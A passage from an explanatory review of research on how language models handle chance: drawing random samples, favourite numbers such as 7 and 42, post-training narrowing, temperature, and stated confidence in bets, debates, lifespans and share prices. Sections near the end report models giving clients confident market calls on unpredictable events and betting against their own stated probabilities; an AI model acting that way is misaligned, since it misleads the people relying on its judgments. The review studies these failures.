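A model can also be good at recognising samples it can't produce. *Flipping Against All Odds* tested how well Llama 3.1 70B recognises flips from 11 coins, with probabilities of heads from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 (the prompts use 1 and 0 for the two sides). Python code generated 100 flips of each coin. The test paired each set of flips with each of the 11 coins and asked the model whether the flips had come from that coin. The right answer is yes for 11 of the 121 pairs and no for the other 110. The whole test was run five times.

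The model was very good at rejecting the wrong coins and made only minor errors on the right ones. The 11 matching pairs are a better test than overall accuracy, because a judge that rejected every pair would still be right 91% of the time. The researchers attribute the errors on those pairs to natural variation in the samples, such as 48 heads from a fair coin. 100 flips of a fair coin produce exactly 50 heads only 8% of the time, so a judge that is too strict will reject many good samples.

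Next, the researchers had the same model produce the flips and then repeated the judging. The model often judged that the flips did not match the coin it had been told to simulate, except for the two coins whose outcome never varies. It tended to match its own samples to coins with a higher probability of 1 than the coin it had been given, because it had produced too many 1s.

Part of that excess came from the prompt's wording. Llama's draws missed the target by an average of 0.25 across 101 coins when the prompt gave only the probability of a 1, and by 0.12 with the better of two wordings that gave both probabilities. The best wording differed from model to model, and none removed the bias. Longer reasoning before the answer didn't consistently help.

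### A source of chance, and control over it

A model can describe a whole distribution in one reply, so the same description is right on every call, as is the same calculation of the odds. Judging a sample is similar, since the model can count the heads and compare the total with the expected number. Of these tasks, only a draw requires the reply to vary from call to call, in the right proportions.

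One possible source of variation in a model's answers is the random draw that picks each token. Gu and colleagues point out that to use this draw, the model would have to make its token probabilities match the exact odds. For the 70:30 choice, it would have to turn the number 70 in the prompt into a logit gap of 0.85. Matching the odds is harder when an answer takes several tokens. For example, "move left" and "move right" begin with the same token, so the model chooses between them only at the second word.

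The other possible source is a random number that the model writes down and then uses. Jang and colleagues tested this with the sampling procedure in their table. The model had to state a number between 0 and 1, then answer A if it was below 0.7 and B otherwise. It applied the rule correctly in all 200 calls, but its "random" numbers ran only from 0.23 to 0.65, so it answered A every time. Truly random numbers would have exceeded 0.7 in about 60 of the calls. With five options, the model often didn't follow the rule. When it had to choose from 1 to 5 with equal probability, its answer matched its stated number in only 37.5% of calls.

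When Gu and colleagues supplied the random number, the draws were correct. In one example, they gave Qwen3-32B the number 0.639 and a list of seven colours. The model divided the range from 0 to 1 into seven equal parts and correctly chose purple, the fifth colour. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed a chi-square test on the digits 0 to 9, and those with at least 8 billion also passed a test on the bell curve. All the models that passed the digit test had the same p-value, 0.23, as expected if they had all converted the same numbers without error.

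Gu and colleagues conclude that the failure lies in generating random numbers. Jang and colleagues attribute it to poor calibration, since the token draw already supplies randomness. The two accounts are compatible, because every call involves randomness that the model doesn't control well enough to produce given odds. Supplying an outside number removes the need for that control, because only one answer is then right. The medical example needs another explanation, since it has a single right answer from the start.

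### Is describing simply the easier task?

One objection is that these experiments compare an easy task with a hard one. If the prompt contains the odds, a model can describe them just by repeating them, so it is unsurprising that describing them is easier than drawing from them. Jang and colleagues accept that describing is easier for current models, but they argue that the difference matters because many applications rely on the harder task.

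The objection is right about the 70:30 choice, where a correct description shows little more than that the model has read the prompt. It is weaker for the surveys, because the answers weren't in the prompt and the model had to rely on what it had learned about Americans. If gaps in that knowledge caused the bad draws, GPT-4o's personas should have done badly on the same questions that it described badly, but the correlation between the two errors was 0.008.

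Drawing isn't equally hard for every model. After post-training, Llama 3.1 8B listed distributions slightly more accurately than its base model did, but drew from them much less accurately. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of behavioural science tasks, most general-purpose models describe the distribution of human responses better than they simulate it, but models trained on human behaviour, such as Centaur-70B, simulate it better than they describe it. Describing is therefore easier than drawing for most assistants as developers now train them, but not for every language model.

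Even a good description of a distribution can mislead someone about how the model will act. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, asked three models to predict the opinions of people in different countries. On 37% of the questions, the most likely answer in the stated distribution differed from the most likely answer in the token probabilities. The stated distributions were closer to real opinion overall because they spread the probability more widely across the answers, much as real opinions are spread. Their top answers were about as accurate as those of the token probabilities.

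A model can also score well without much knowledge by spreading the probability over the options. Of the 66 countries and regions in the survey, the distributions stated by OLMo 3.1 32B fitted Mongolia second best, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Mongolian opinions being spread almost evenly over the options, so a noncommittal description matches them well. An even split can't explain GPT-4o's accuracy on the 70:30 choice, because it would miss by 0.20, and GPT-4o's descriptions never missed by more than 0.09.

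## Where the preferred outcomes come from

GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of calls that requested a random whole number from 1 to 100. When Jang and colleagues told it not to pick 42, it never did, but it picked 37 in 52% of calls. When they excluded 7 from the numbers 1 to 10, it picked 3 in 71% of calls. Why a model prefers 42 is therefore a separate question from why it prefers any one number so strongly. If 42 is common in training text, that might explain why the model picks it first, but it wouldn't explain why the model picks another number more than half the time when 42 is excluded.

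### Names and positions

One problem from Lovering and colleagues helps separate the effect of a colour's name from the effect of its position. They gave several models a choice between 51 purple and 98 white items, then swapped the colour names but not the numbers. The table shows the probability of "purple" in each version.

| | 51 purple, 98 white | 51 white, 98 purple |
|---|---|---|
| Correct probability | 0.342 | 0.658 |
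| Mixtral 8x7B | 1.000 | 0.899 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.687 | 0.955 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.999 | 0.048 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.014 | 1.000 |

Mixtral and Llama favoured purple both times, even when white was almost twice as common. Yi favoured whichever colour came first. Both times, GPT-4 Turbo favoured the colour that had the higher number and came second, so either the number or the order could explain its choice.

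Name and position can also interact. In all 100 problems with purple first and white second, GPT-4o-mini put most of its probability on purple, although white had the higher number in half of them. When white came first, the model tended to favor the color with the higher number.

Order also mattered when Gu and colleagues rearranged a list of directions, and "up" was no longer the most frequent choice. If the preference depended only on how common a word is in training text, reordering the list would not have changed it.

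Lovering and colleagues suggest that training data plays a large role in the colour preferences, because similar models tend to rank the colours similarly. Their correlations give this only mixed support. GPT-4o's ranking correlates at 0.46 with that of GPT-4o-mini and at −0.61 with that of GPT-4 Turbo, though all three models come from OpenAI, and at 0.62 with that of Google's Gemma 2 9B. The suggestion is still a conjecture, because it is based on these similarities rather than on a count of colour words in the training data.

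### Counting numbers in text

Lovering and colleagues did measure how often numbers appear in text. The training text of the models they tested isn't public, so they used Dolma, an open collection of 3 trillion tokens, as a stand-in. For each problem, they calculated the difference between the log frequencies of the two numbers in the prompt and correlated it with the model's error.

On the colour problems, base models tended to make larger errors when the frequency gap was wider, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.71. Post-training weakened or reversed this relationship. Correlations for post-trained models ranged from 0.57 for Llama 3.1 8B to −0.61 for GPT-4o-mini, and all four OpenAI models had correlations of −0.40 or below.

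Part of this pattern could arise even if frequency had no effect. Small numbers are generally more common in text than large ones, so numbers that differ widely in frequency are often far apart in value. A model that always splits its probability evenly has a total variation distance of only 0.03 for a bag with 8 red and 9 blue marbles, but 0.32 for one with 2 red and 9 blue. A model that always names the more common colour shows the opposite pattern, with distances of 0.47 and 0.18. The base models divided their probability fairly evenly and the OpenAI models mostly followed the higher number. Those habits alone would be expected to produce correlations with the observed signs, so a simple correlation can't separate their influence from an effect of frequency.

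These counts are also of the numbers in the prompt, not the numbers that models give as answers. They are at most indirect evidence about the preference for 7 or 42, and they aren't evidence about the preference for "heads".

### Numbers that look random

Gu and colleagues say that the preference for 7 and 42 "probably" reflects how often these numbers appear in training data. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) draws a similar conclusion from the answers of six models, all of which preferred 7 when choosing from 1 to 10. Both conclusions are inferences from the models' answers, and neither study counted the numbers in any training text.

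People favour 7 as well. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* cites surveys in which 28.4% of 1,770 people named 7 when asked for a number from 0 to 9. The psychologists Kubovy and Psotka, who ran one of these surveys, thought that people look for an answer that seems spontaneous and settle on 7 because the other digits seem too obvious. The digits 0 and 1 are at one end of the range, 5 is a traditional midpoint, and the others belong to familiar series such as 2, 4, 6, 8 and 3, 6, 9.

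*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* checks this account against the exact probabilities that open models give to each whole number, in ranges from 1–5 up to 1–100. The models match it only in part:

- Base models gave the lowest and highest numbers about 30% to 60% of the probability of an average number in between. Post-trained models almost never chose either end.
- Most post-trained models preferred odd numbers in the range 1–100, but in 1–20 and 1–30 a third of them preferred even ones.
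- Models hardly avoided the midpoint. The post-trained Gemma 3 1B gave 15 a probability of 0.997 when choosing from 1 to 30.
- Post-trained models avoided round numbers, which isn't part of the human account. In the range 1–100, base models gave multiples of 10 about 92% of their fair share, and post-trained models gave them almost nothing.

Even the tendency to avoid end points isn't universal. When Jang and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3.2 for a number from 1 to 100, it gave 1 in 33% of calls, more often than any other number.

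Base models didn't avoid round numbers, so that tendency must have come from post-training. It may have arisen because the people who write or rate example answers think 37 looks more random than 40, but this too is a conjecture.

The evidence on whether a model inherits its favourite from its base model is mixed. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found that the base versions of Llama 3.1 already chose 7 most often from 0 to 10, and that post-training strengthened this preference. In the range 1–30, however, the base version of Gemma 3 4B chose 17 slightly less than 1 time in 30, while the post-trained version gave it a probability of more than 99.9%. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B preferred 17, with a probability of 0.178, but the post-trained version almost never chose it and gave 15 a probability of 0.993. On the interval problems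 from Lovering and colleagues, the base and post-trained versions of a model had the same most probable number 48% of the time, compared with about 25% if their choices were unrelated. These results suggest that a base model's preferences have some influence on the post-trained model's favourite but often don't determine it.

### Base models and their post-trained versions

The evidence on the strength of the preference is more consistent. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* compares 15 base models with their post-trained versions on the range 1–30, and all 15 were further from an even spread after post-training. The increase in total variation distance from uniform ranged from 0.115 for SmolLM2-1.7B to 0.831 for Gemma 3 4B, which ended up almost as far from uniform as possible. Applying top-p at 0.95 added a median of only 0.035, so sampling settings explain little of the concentration.

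Gu and colleagues found the same change in the probabilities for the digits 0 to 9, with reasoning switched off. OLMo3-7B-Think gave 3 a probability of 69%, while its base model gave no digit more than 14%. From their figures, the distance from an even spread is 0.65 for the post-trained model and 0.11 for the base model.

West and Potts compared the base versions of Llama 3.1, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with four post-trained versions of each. On a chi-square measure, the post-trained models were roughly ten or more times further from uniform than the base models. The 70-billion-parameter models did worse than the smaller ones. In lists of ten random numbers, base models most often produced three repeats, as a true random generator does, while all the post-trained models most often produced none.

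The base models were also harder to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that used the model's own move probabilities, the large base model's loss rate was 15 percentage points higher than its win rate. For the four post-trained versions, the gap was 21 to 50 points. A perfectly random player would break even, so even the base model was somewhat predictable.

An even target can make a base model look better than it is, because a model that spreads its probability evenly by default will score well. Jang and colleagues also used uneven targets, which are harder to match. They compared three base models with their post-trained versions on five distributions, using 200 draws for each. The table gives total variation distances for three of the targets and the mean for all five.

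| Target | Llama 3.1 8B, base | Llama, post-trained | Mistral 7B, base | Mistral, post-trained | Qwen2.5 7B, base | Qwen, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70:30 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 40:10:0:10:40 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 50:20:10:10:10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Mean of all five | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.54 |

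All three base models failed both uneven five-way targets by the researchers' standard, a distance above 0.20, so post-training can't have ruined an ability that was intact before. But the base models seem to fail in a different way. A model that ignored the odds and gave every option 20% would miss the two targets by 0.40 and 0.30, close to what the base models scored. Always naming a most likely option would produce distances of 0.60 and 0.50, exactly what the post-trained Qwen scored. Many distributions can produce the same distance, so these matches suggest a difference but don't prove it.

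The post-trained Llama did better than its base model on the 70:30 choice. It was off by 0.02, which is as close as a perfect sampler would usually get with 200 draws. But it was off by 0.41 on a fair coin, compared with 0.05 for the base model, so its good result on the 70:30 choice probably doesn't reflect a general ability to follow odds.

### Turning post-training up and down

One weakness of these comparisons is that the base models got three worked examples in the prompt, while the post-trained models got a plain request. The worse results might also come from any further training, not from learning to follow instructions in particular. Three more experiments by Jang and colleagues help address these doubts.

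The first used OLMo-2, whose developers released the model at every stage of its training. The mean distance from the five targets was 0.236 for the base model. It rose to 0.321 after training on example answers, to 0.411 after a stage that made preferred answers more likely than rejected ones, and to 0.442 after reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program can check. Each stage started from the result of the previous one, so the figures don't show how much each kind of training would increase the distance on its own.

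Qwen2.5-Coder starts from the same base model as the Qwen2.5 assistant, but its further training uses trillions of tokens of ordinary text instead of instructions. Its mean distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203, while the assistant's was 0.540, so further training does not in itself cause the problem.

The last experiment changed the amount of post-training directly. A model's behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, and post-training adjusts them. Jang and colleagues subtracted the base model's weights from those of the post-trained model, then added a fraction α of the difference back to the base model:

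weights(α) = base + α × (post-trained − base)

An α of 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the released post-trained model, and 1.25 moves the weights a quarter further from the base model than post-training did. The prompt was the same throughout, so only the weights could affect the results.

| α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, example answers only | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
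| Qwen2.5, full post-training | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

This is the strongest evidence that the post-training update itself causes the damage. The point at 1.25 deserves less weight than the others, because extending the update beyond the released model could disturb the model's behaviour in other ways.

The experiment also shows that larger errors don't always mean collapse. For Qwen2.5, the average probability of the model's top answer rose from 0.59 at α = 0 to 0.85 at α = 1. For OLMo-2, it rose only from 0.40 to 0.48, close to the 0.46 a perfect sampler would average on these targets. OLMo-2 must therefore have favoured the wrong options, or concentrated too much on some targets and too little on others.

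### Why a higher temperature doesn't rescue the draw

If post-training makes the probabilities too sharp, raising the temperature looks like the obvious remedy. The logits show why it doesn't work. For GPT-4o's 70:30 choice, the gap between the logits of A and B was a little over 14. Temperature divides this gap, so the temperature T that would restore the right odds has to satisfy:

exp(14 / T) = 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33

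14 / T = ln 2.33 = 0.847

T = 14 / 0.847 = 16.5

Jang and colleagues therefore estimate that the temperature would need to be about 17, but OpenAI's service allows at most 2. At a temperature of 2, the odds against B would be exp(7), or about 1,100 to 1, so the model would answer B about once in 1,100 calls instead of 300 times in 1,000.

Even a service that allowed a temperature of 17 would not solve the problem, because each target needs a different setting. For a three-way choice with odds of 50:30:20, the gap between the top two options was 3.75, so matching the 50:30 ratio would take a temperature of about 7. For a five-way choice with top odds of 40:30, the gap exceeded 16, so the temperature would have to be at least 56. Temperature also cannot reverse the order of two options, so a model that gives the less likely colour a higher probability will do so at any setting.

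High temperatures also make stray tokens more likely. Suppose there are 100,000 other tokens, each with a logit 20 below that of A. At a temperature of 1, their combined probability is about 0.02%. At a temperature of 17, each is almost a third as likely as A, so the model would give a valid answer only about once in 21,000 calls.

West and Potts observed a milder version of this effect. They raised the temperature of the smaller post-trained Llama models, up to 3, until the entropy of the next token was at least as high as the base model's. The valid answers were still less uniform than the base model's, because much of the added entropy had gone to invalid answers.

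### How training on single answers could narrow the choice

Like Wagner and Abend, Jang and colleagues argue that rewarding one answer at a time favours collapse. The usual penalty for moving away from the earlier model limits this, but a small difference in reward can still have a large effect. If r_H and r_T are the rewards for answering heads and tails, and β is the strength of the penalty in its standard form, the best logit gap is:

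new gap = old gap + (r_H − r_T) / β

Suppose the earlier model gives heads a probability of 55%, a log-odds gap of 0.2 over tails. If the reward for heads is only 0.1 higher than for tails and β is 0.02, training adds 5 to the gap and raises the probability of heads to 99.5%.

Under the formula, the model keeps its original lean if both answers earn exactly the same reward. The argument therefore depends on some small difference in reward, perhaps because raters or an automatic grader find one answer slightly more natural. That difference would also explain why post-training can replace the base model's favourite, since the reward could outweigh the original lean. None of these studies measured the rewards for "heads" or "17", so this mechanism is plausible but not established.

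Mistral 7B is the hardest case to explain by rewards alone. According to public descriptions, its developers trained it on example answers without using human preferences as rewards. Its post-trained version still missed the 70:30 choice by 0.30, as a model would if it always named the likelier option, and its mean distance was more than twice the base model's. OLMo-2 also got worse after training on example answers, before any preference training. In West and Potts's tests of single-number choices, the Llama version trained only on example answers was the least skewed of the four post-trained versions, but still much further from uniform than the base model.

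Training on example answers uses the same objective as pretraining, so it should preserve an even split if the examples contain one. But a typical instruction comes with a single answer, and often only one answer is right. A model trained on many such examples may develop a general tendency to commit to one answer, even for coins and dice. That would explain Mistral's results. Training on preferences and rewards would then strengthen the tendency in models that go through those later stages. The OLMo-2 results fit this sequence, but testing it would require training the same base model separately with each method.

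## Stated confidence in a guess about a chance event

Always guessing the same face of a fair die doesn't make a model less accurate, but the model is overconfident if it says it is nearly sure of its guess.

### One roll, several numbers

Suppose a user asks a model for the probability that a fair die lands on 4. The model answers one in six, and when the user asks for its confidence in that figure, it gives 99%. The user then rolls a die out of sight and asks for a guess. The model guesses 4 and gives the guess a 90% chance of being right.

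The 99% is confidence that one in six is the correct probability, which anyone can work out, so those two numbers are compatible. The 90% is confidence that the guess is right, which happens exactly when the die shows 4, so it should also be one in six, or 16.7%.

Anyone who acted on both numbers could lose money whatever the die showed. A ticket that pays $1 if the roll is a 4 is worth buying for 85 cents at a probability of 90%, and worth selling for 20 cents at a probability of one in six. Someone who did both would lose 65 cents. The 90% is also a poor forecast, with an expected Brier score of 0.68, compared with 0.14 for a forecast of 16.7%.

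The probability a model assigns to the token "4" is also different from its stated confidence. GPT-4.1 assigned "4" a probability of 0.924 on a fair die, but this doesn't mean that the model would put the chance of rolling a 4 at 92%. Whether token probabilities should match the odds is disputed, but either way they are not a report of belief.

| Quantity, for a fair die | Correct value |
|---|---|
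| Stated probability of a 4 | 16.7% |
| Stated confidence that 16.7% is the right probability | Close to 100% |
| Stated confidence that the hidden roll is a 4 | 16.7% |
| Token probability of "4" as a prediction | Any value predicts equally well |

Some researchers measure a model's confidence in an answer using token probabilities from a follow-up question. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) ask a model whether its own answer is true or false, then divide the probability of "T" by the combined probability of "T" and "F". If the model guesses that a fair six-sided die will land on 4, the result should be 16.7%, even if the model had a 100% chance of guessing 4.

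### Bets on a fair coin and on real events

No published test seems to have models predict flips or rolls and state their confidence in each prediction. Mondal and colleagues come close in their work with dice and coins, but they compare models' answers about the odds with token probabilities, not with stated confidence.

A small betting test by Pal and colleagues is a partial substitute. They gave seven models $100 and offered a bet on a fair coin, at market prices that implied a 25% or a 75% chance of heads. In one version, the models had to size the bet by the Kelly criterion, a standard rule for how much of one's capital to stake:

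stake = (p − m) / (1 − m)

Here p is the bettor's probability for the side they back, and m is the market's. If the market puts heads at 25%, a bettor who thinks the coin is fair should stake a third of their money on heads, and one who is 90% sure of heads should stake 87%, so we can infer the bettor's probability from the stake. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash staked exactly the right amount at both prices. GPT-4o mini and Mistral Small backed the right side but missed the best stake by $8 to $21, and Gemma 2 9B sometimes backed the wrong side.

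The stronger models can therefore act on the odds of a fair coin. But they were told to estimate the probability before betting, and were never asked to guess a side and then state their confidence in that guess. A model could pass this test and still claim 90% confidence in its guess about a coin flip.

With real events, the same models often bet against their stated probabilities. Pal and colleagues took 366 open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, asked each model for a probability, and then had it bet on the question while showing it the market price. A model that gives an event a 60% chance when the market price is 45% should bet on "yes". No model bet on the side its probability favoured more than 79% of the time in any setup, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time. The models' choice of side hardly changed when the researchers changed the goal of the bet,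 so the bets weren't random.

A sensible bettor who sees the market's price might move their estimate towards it, but that would only shrink the bet, not reverse it. Random variation between the two requests is a better explanation for a reversal. If a model's probability is close to the market's, a small change can move it to the other side of the market's price.

Newer models do better on a broader test by Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They put 16 prompts to nine models for each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability, and others for a decision or a bet. A bet that wins r points if an event happens and loses one point otherwise is worth taking if

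p > 1 / (r + 1)

A fair die has a 1 in 6 chance, or about 17%, of landing on 4. A model that uses the right odds should therefore refuse a bet on 4 at 4 to 1, which is profitable on average only if the chance is above 20%, and accept one at 9 to 1, which is profitable if the chance is above 10%.

Smolin and Wilder then tested whether a single number per case, representing the model's degree of belief, could predict its responses to held-out prompts. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of responses correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The best models' stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses combined. GPT-5.6 Terra also acted close to the thresholds in its instructions. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the same decision was framed as a bet.

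An earlier study of medical diagnosis, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), had a similar result. Models' decisions reflected information about the patient that their stated probabilities left out, but the gap was small for the strongest models. The conflict that Pal and colleagues found may therefore be largely limited to older and weaker models, although Pal and colleagues used market questions, which differ from the later tasks. All these tests measure consistency rather than accuracy, so a model that gave a roll of 4 a 90% chance and bet accordingly would pass.

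Even a consistent model can give different numbers in separate conversations. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each one. Differences in the reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the answers.

### Guessing when a stranger will die

The right confidence for a guess about a lifespan is less obvious than for a guess about a die roll, but a tester can still calculate it. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) presents a test called LifeEval based on this idea. In a typical question, a model learns that an American man has lived to at least 25, guesses the age at which he will die, and estimates how likely that guess is to be within five years of the truth. Across questions, the allowed error is 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.

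The true probability comes from the US government's life tables. For a guess of age k and an allowed error of r years, it is

P = Σᵢ Sᵢ qᵢ, for ages i from k − r to k + r

Sᵢ is the chance that the person lives to age i, and qᵢ is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. Each guess has a known chance of being right, so the researchers don't need to wait for anyone to die or average over many outcomes.

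Eleven models from 2024 and 2025 were far too confident in the hardest guesses and not confident enough in the easiest. When a guess could be off by up to one year, they stated an average confidence of 34.2%, but the true figure was 9.6%. When it could be off by up to 20 years, they stated 80.5%, but the true figure was 92.0%. Psychologists have found the same "hard-easy effect" in people.

| Average on LifeEval | Reasoning models | Chat models |
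|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| True chance of being right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Correlation between the two | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Rise in overconfidence with difficulty | 0.168 | 0.732 |
| Confidence given as a multiple of 5% | 61.1% | 91.4% |

The best possible guesses would have been right 56.8% of the time, and even the chat models were only about four percentage points below that. But they misjudged how good a guess could be. In the fourth row, a score of 0 would mean that overconfidence didn't depend on difficulty, and a model that always gave the same confidence would score about 1. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996 and stated an average confidence of 79.8%.

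Models may have learned the life tables in training, which would make the test easier. An automated check found strong signs of specific table values in 71.5% of DeepSeek-R1's responses and 71.0% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. But it found them in only 0.1% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's responses, and that model's average confidence was still within two points of its true chance of being right. So recalling the tables can't explain all of the reasoning models' advantage.

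Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, avoid the problem by inventing the worlds that their questions describe. Their program generates short memos about loan defaults, peer review and leaks of confidential information, and hides some of the facts that decide each outcome. The exact probability then follows from the program, but the model has to estimate it from the memo and some examples with known outcomes. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much a stated probability q costs compared with the true one, p:

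KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

In one memo, a paper has an 86% chance of acceptance. An estimate of 80% receives a penalty of 0.012, while an estimate of 99% receives 0.25, about 20 times as much, although it is only about twice as far from 86%. Among 16 models with 25 examples each, GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average penalty for peer review and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest for the other two subjects. Both did better than models built to output probabilities, though some of those were much cheaper to run.

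### Two debaters who both expect to win

In a debate with one winner, the two sides' chances of winning must add up to 100%, even though nobody knows either chance exactly. Calibrated debaters would therefore average 50% over many debates, whichever side was stronger. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 policy debates among ten models. After each of three speeches, the models privately rated their chance of winning from 0 to 100.

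| Debate | Average after the opening | Average after the last speech |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| A model against its own copy | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| Its own copy, told the chance is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |

In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides ended with a confidence of at least 75%. Two debaters can disagree about who is ahead, so Prasad and Nguyen overstate the problem when they call this a logical impossibility. But the average confidence can't be right, since only one side can win. A debate against an identical copy is especially close to a coin flip because neither side is more capable.

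Telling the models the odds lowered their average initial confidence to 50.0%, although individual models still ranged from 36% to 57%. Their confidence then rose again as they argued, even though the opponent was making equally good arguments. Part of the overconfidence may come from the prompt, which told models to think of their rating as a bet in dollars. Some models may have treated the bet as a show of commitment rather than a probability.

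College debaters in an earlier study were also overconfident before a debate, putting their own chances of winning at 65.0% on average. But their answers varied far more than the models' did.

### Market questions with an impressive display

In the debates, models stated inflated probabilities. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, studied a different failure, in which the model states a probability near 50% but acts as though it knew more. In the main test, Aggarwal asked 12 models whether a share price would be higher ten trading days later, which is close to a coin flip. Each model could tell the client which way the price would move and with what probability, run a web search that could not reveal the future price, or decline because nobody can reliably know.

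Aggarwal varied only the information that came with the question. The models made a call, or "committed", in 6.5% of cases with the question alone, 14.8% with two past prices, and 54.0% with a full panel of technical indicators. The average distance of their stated probabilities from 50% rose from 4.7 to 7.7 percentage points.

Most of these commitments were weak. The 54.0% counts every call, including one that puts the chance of a rise at 52%. The figure drops to 7.5% if only probabilities at least 15 points from 50% count. An answer of 52% isn't self-contradictory, but it gives a client a market call when the model could have answered that the outcome was unpredictable.

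The calls also did worse than chance. Their Brier score was 0.281, compared with 0.250 for always saying 50%, and fewer than half of the calls that took a side were right. But there were only 40 cases, and the models agreed with one another about 90% of the time on any one case, so a market that happened to reverse direction during the test period could explain the result.

The panel has nearly the same effect when its numbers are false. In a second test with 24 cases, the models committed 24.5% of the time with a few basic figures, 37.6% with a full panel and 36.8% when every number on the full panel was false. The models varied widely. Four never committed, three nearly always did, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from 4.2% with the basic figures to 62.5% with the real panel.

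When instructed to classify the question first, the models called it unpredictable 90% of the time at the full panel, and commitment fell from 54.0% to 10.2%. Aggarwal also describes the same models as near-perfect on questions about an explicitly labelled fair coin. A model that handles a coin correctly may therefore not treat an equally uncertain event the same way when that event is presented with charts and figures.

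### A small model trained on dice and coins

If models already recognise chance events, a little training might teach them to act accordingly. Aggarwal trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. Some cases included an impressive panel that didn't help, and others included one that answered the question, so the model couldn't succeed by declining whenever it saw a panel.

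On the original 40 share-price cases, the trained model never made a prediction, however much information it was given. With so few cases, its true prediction rate could still be as high as 8.8%. When given two past prices, it requested a web search in 27 of the 40 cases instead of declining properly, although no search could help.

A model could get the same result by declining every question about the future. To test for this, Aggarwal used 240 new questions, including some about a die that someone had already rolled and covered, and some about whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now would ring before the hour. The trained model declined all 54 present-tense questions it couldn't answer and none of the 48 future-tense questions it could answer. It may still have relied on words such as "fair" and "covered", which often appear in the unanswerable questions.

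The training worked poorly when the answer format left no room for reasoning. Across the trained versions, accuracy on answerable questions fell from 88.9–98.6% to 46.3–77.8%. Versions trained on all 540 cases still rarely made predictions on unpredictable questions, but they often ran a useless search instead of refusing. One version, trained on a slightly smaller set, made a prediction on all 48 unpredictable questions about cryptocurrency and weather, and its probabilities were on average 18.5 percentage points away from 50%.

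The model's stated confidence also became less accurate. Under the rigid format, the main versions' stated confidence averaged 84.0% on answerable questions, but only 57.2% of their answers were correct. The training examples used only two probabilities, 90% for yes and 10% for no. Training a model to recognise chance events can therefore make its stated confidence less accurate if the examples contain no intermediate probabilities.

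### Where a 90% could come from

None of these studies explains why a model would give each face of a die a one in six chance but state 90% confidence in its own guess about the same roll. Several causes are plausible, and indirect evidence supports each.

The model may take a question about confidence as a question about its method. Someone who guesses "4" for a die roll and is then asked "How confident are you?" might reasonably answer that they understood the question and gave a valid reply. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of confidence on 200 multiple-choice questions, warns that stated probabilities may partly reflect the framing of the prompt. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) shows that such effects can be large. In situations that called for uncertainty, one model wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time in words, 27% when it could abstain and 80% when it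 had to choose a number.

This shows that the form of the question matters, but it doesn't show that models read the question as one about method. A direct test would compare "How confident are you?" with "What is the probability that the die shows 4?" after the same guess. Clear wording alone wouldn't eliminate overconfidence in general, because LifeEval specifies what the confidence refers to and the stated confidence is still 34.2% where 9.6% is right.

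Models may also copy the way people talk about confidence. People say "I'm 90% sure" far more often about facts and plans than about dice, so a model could have learned the phrase without learning when it applies. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes results suggesting that confidence scores imitate the training text instead of reflecting uncertainty. The round numbers in LifeEval fit this account, since people also round their confidence. By contrast, fewer than 1% of the token probabilities that Michael and colleagues measured were multiples of 5%. But rounding to the nearest 5% changes a number by at most 2.5 points, so it could turn 16.7% into 15% but not into 90%.

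Training on questions with one right answer is a third possible explanation. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) points out that the ideal confidence is 100% for a mathematics problem, but not for an event that depends on chance. Suppose a model answers 90% of its training questions correctly and learns to state the same confidence every time. Stating 90% gives it the best Brier score of any fixed confidence, and it looks well calibrated in training. But it would also state 90% confidence in a guess about the roll of a fair six-sided die, which has only a one-in-six chance of being right.

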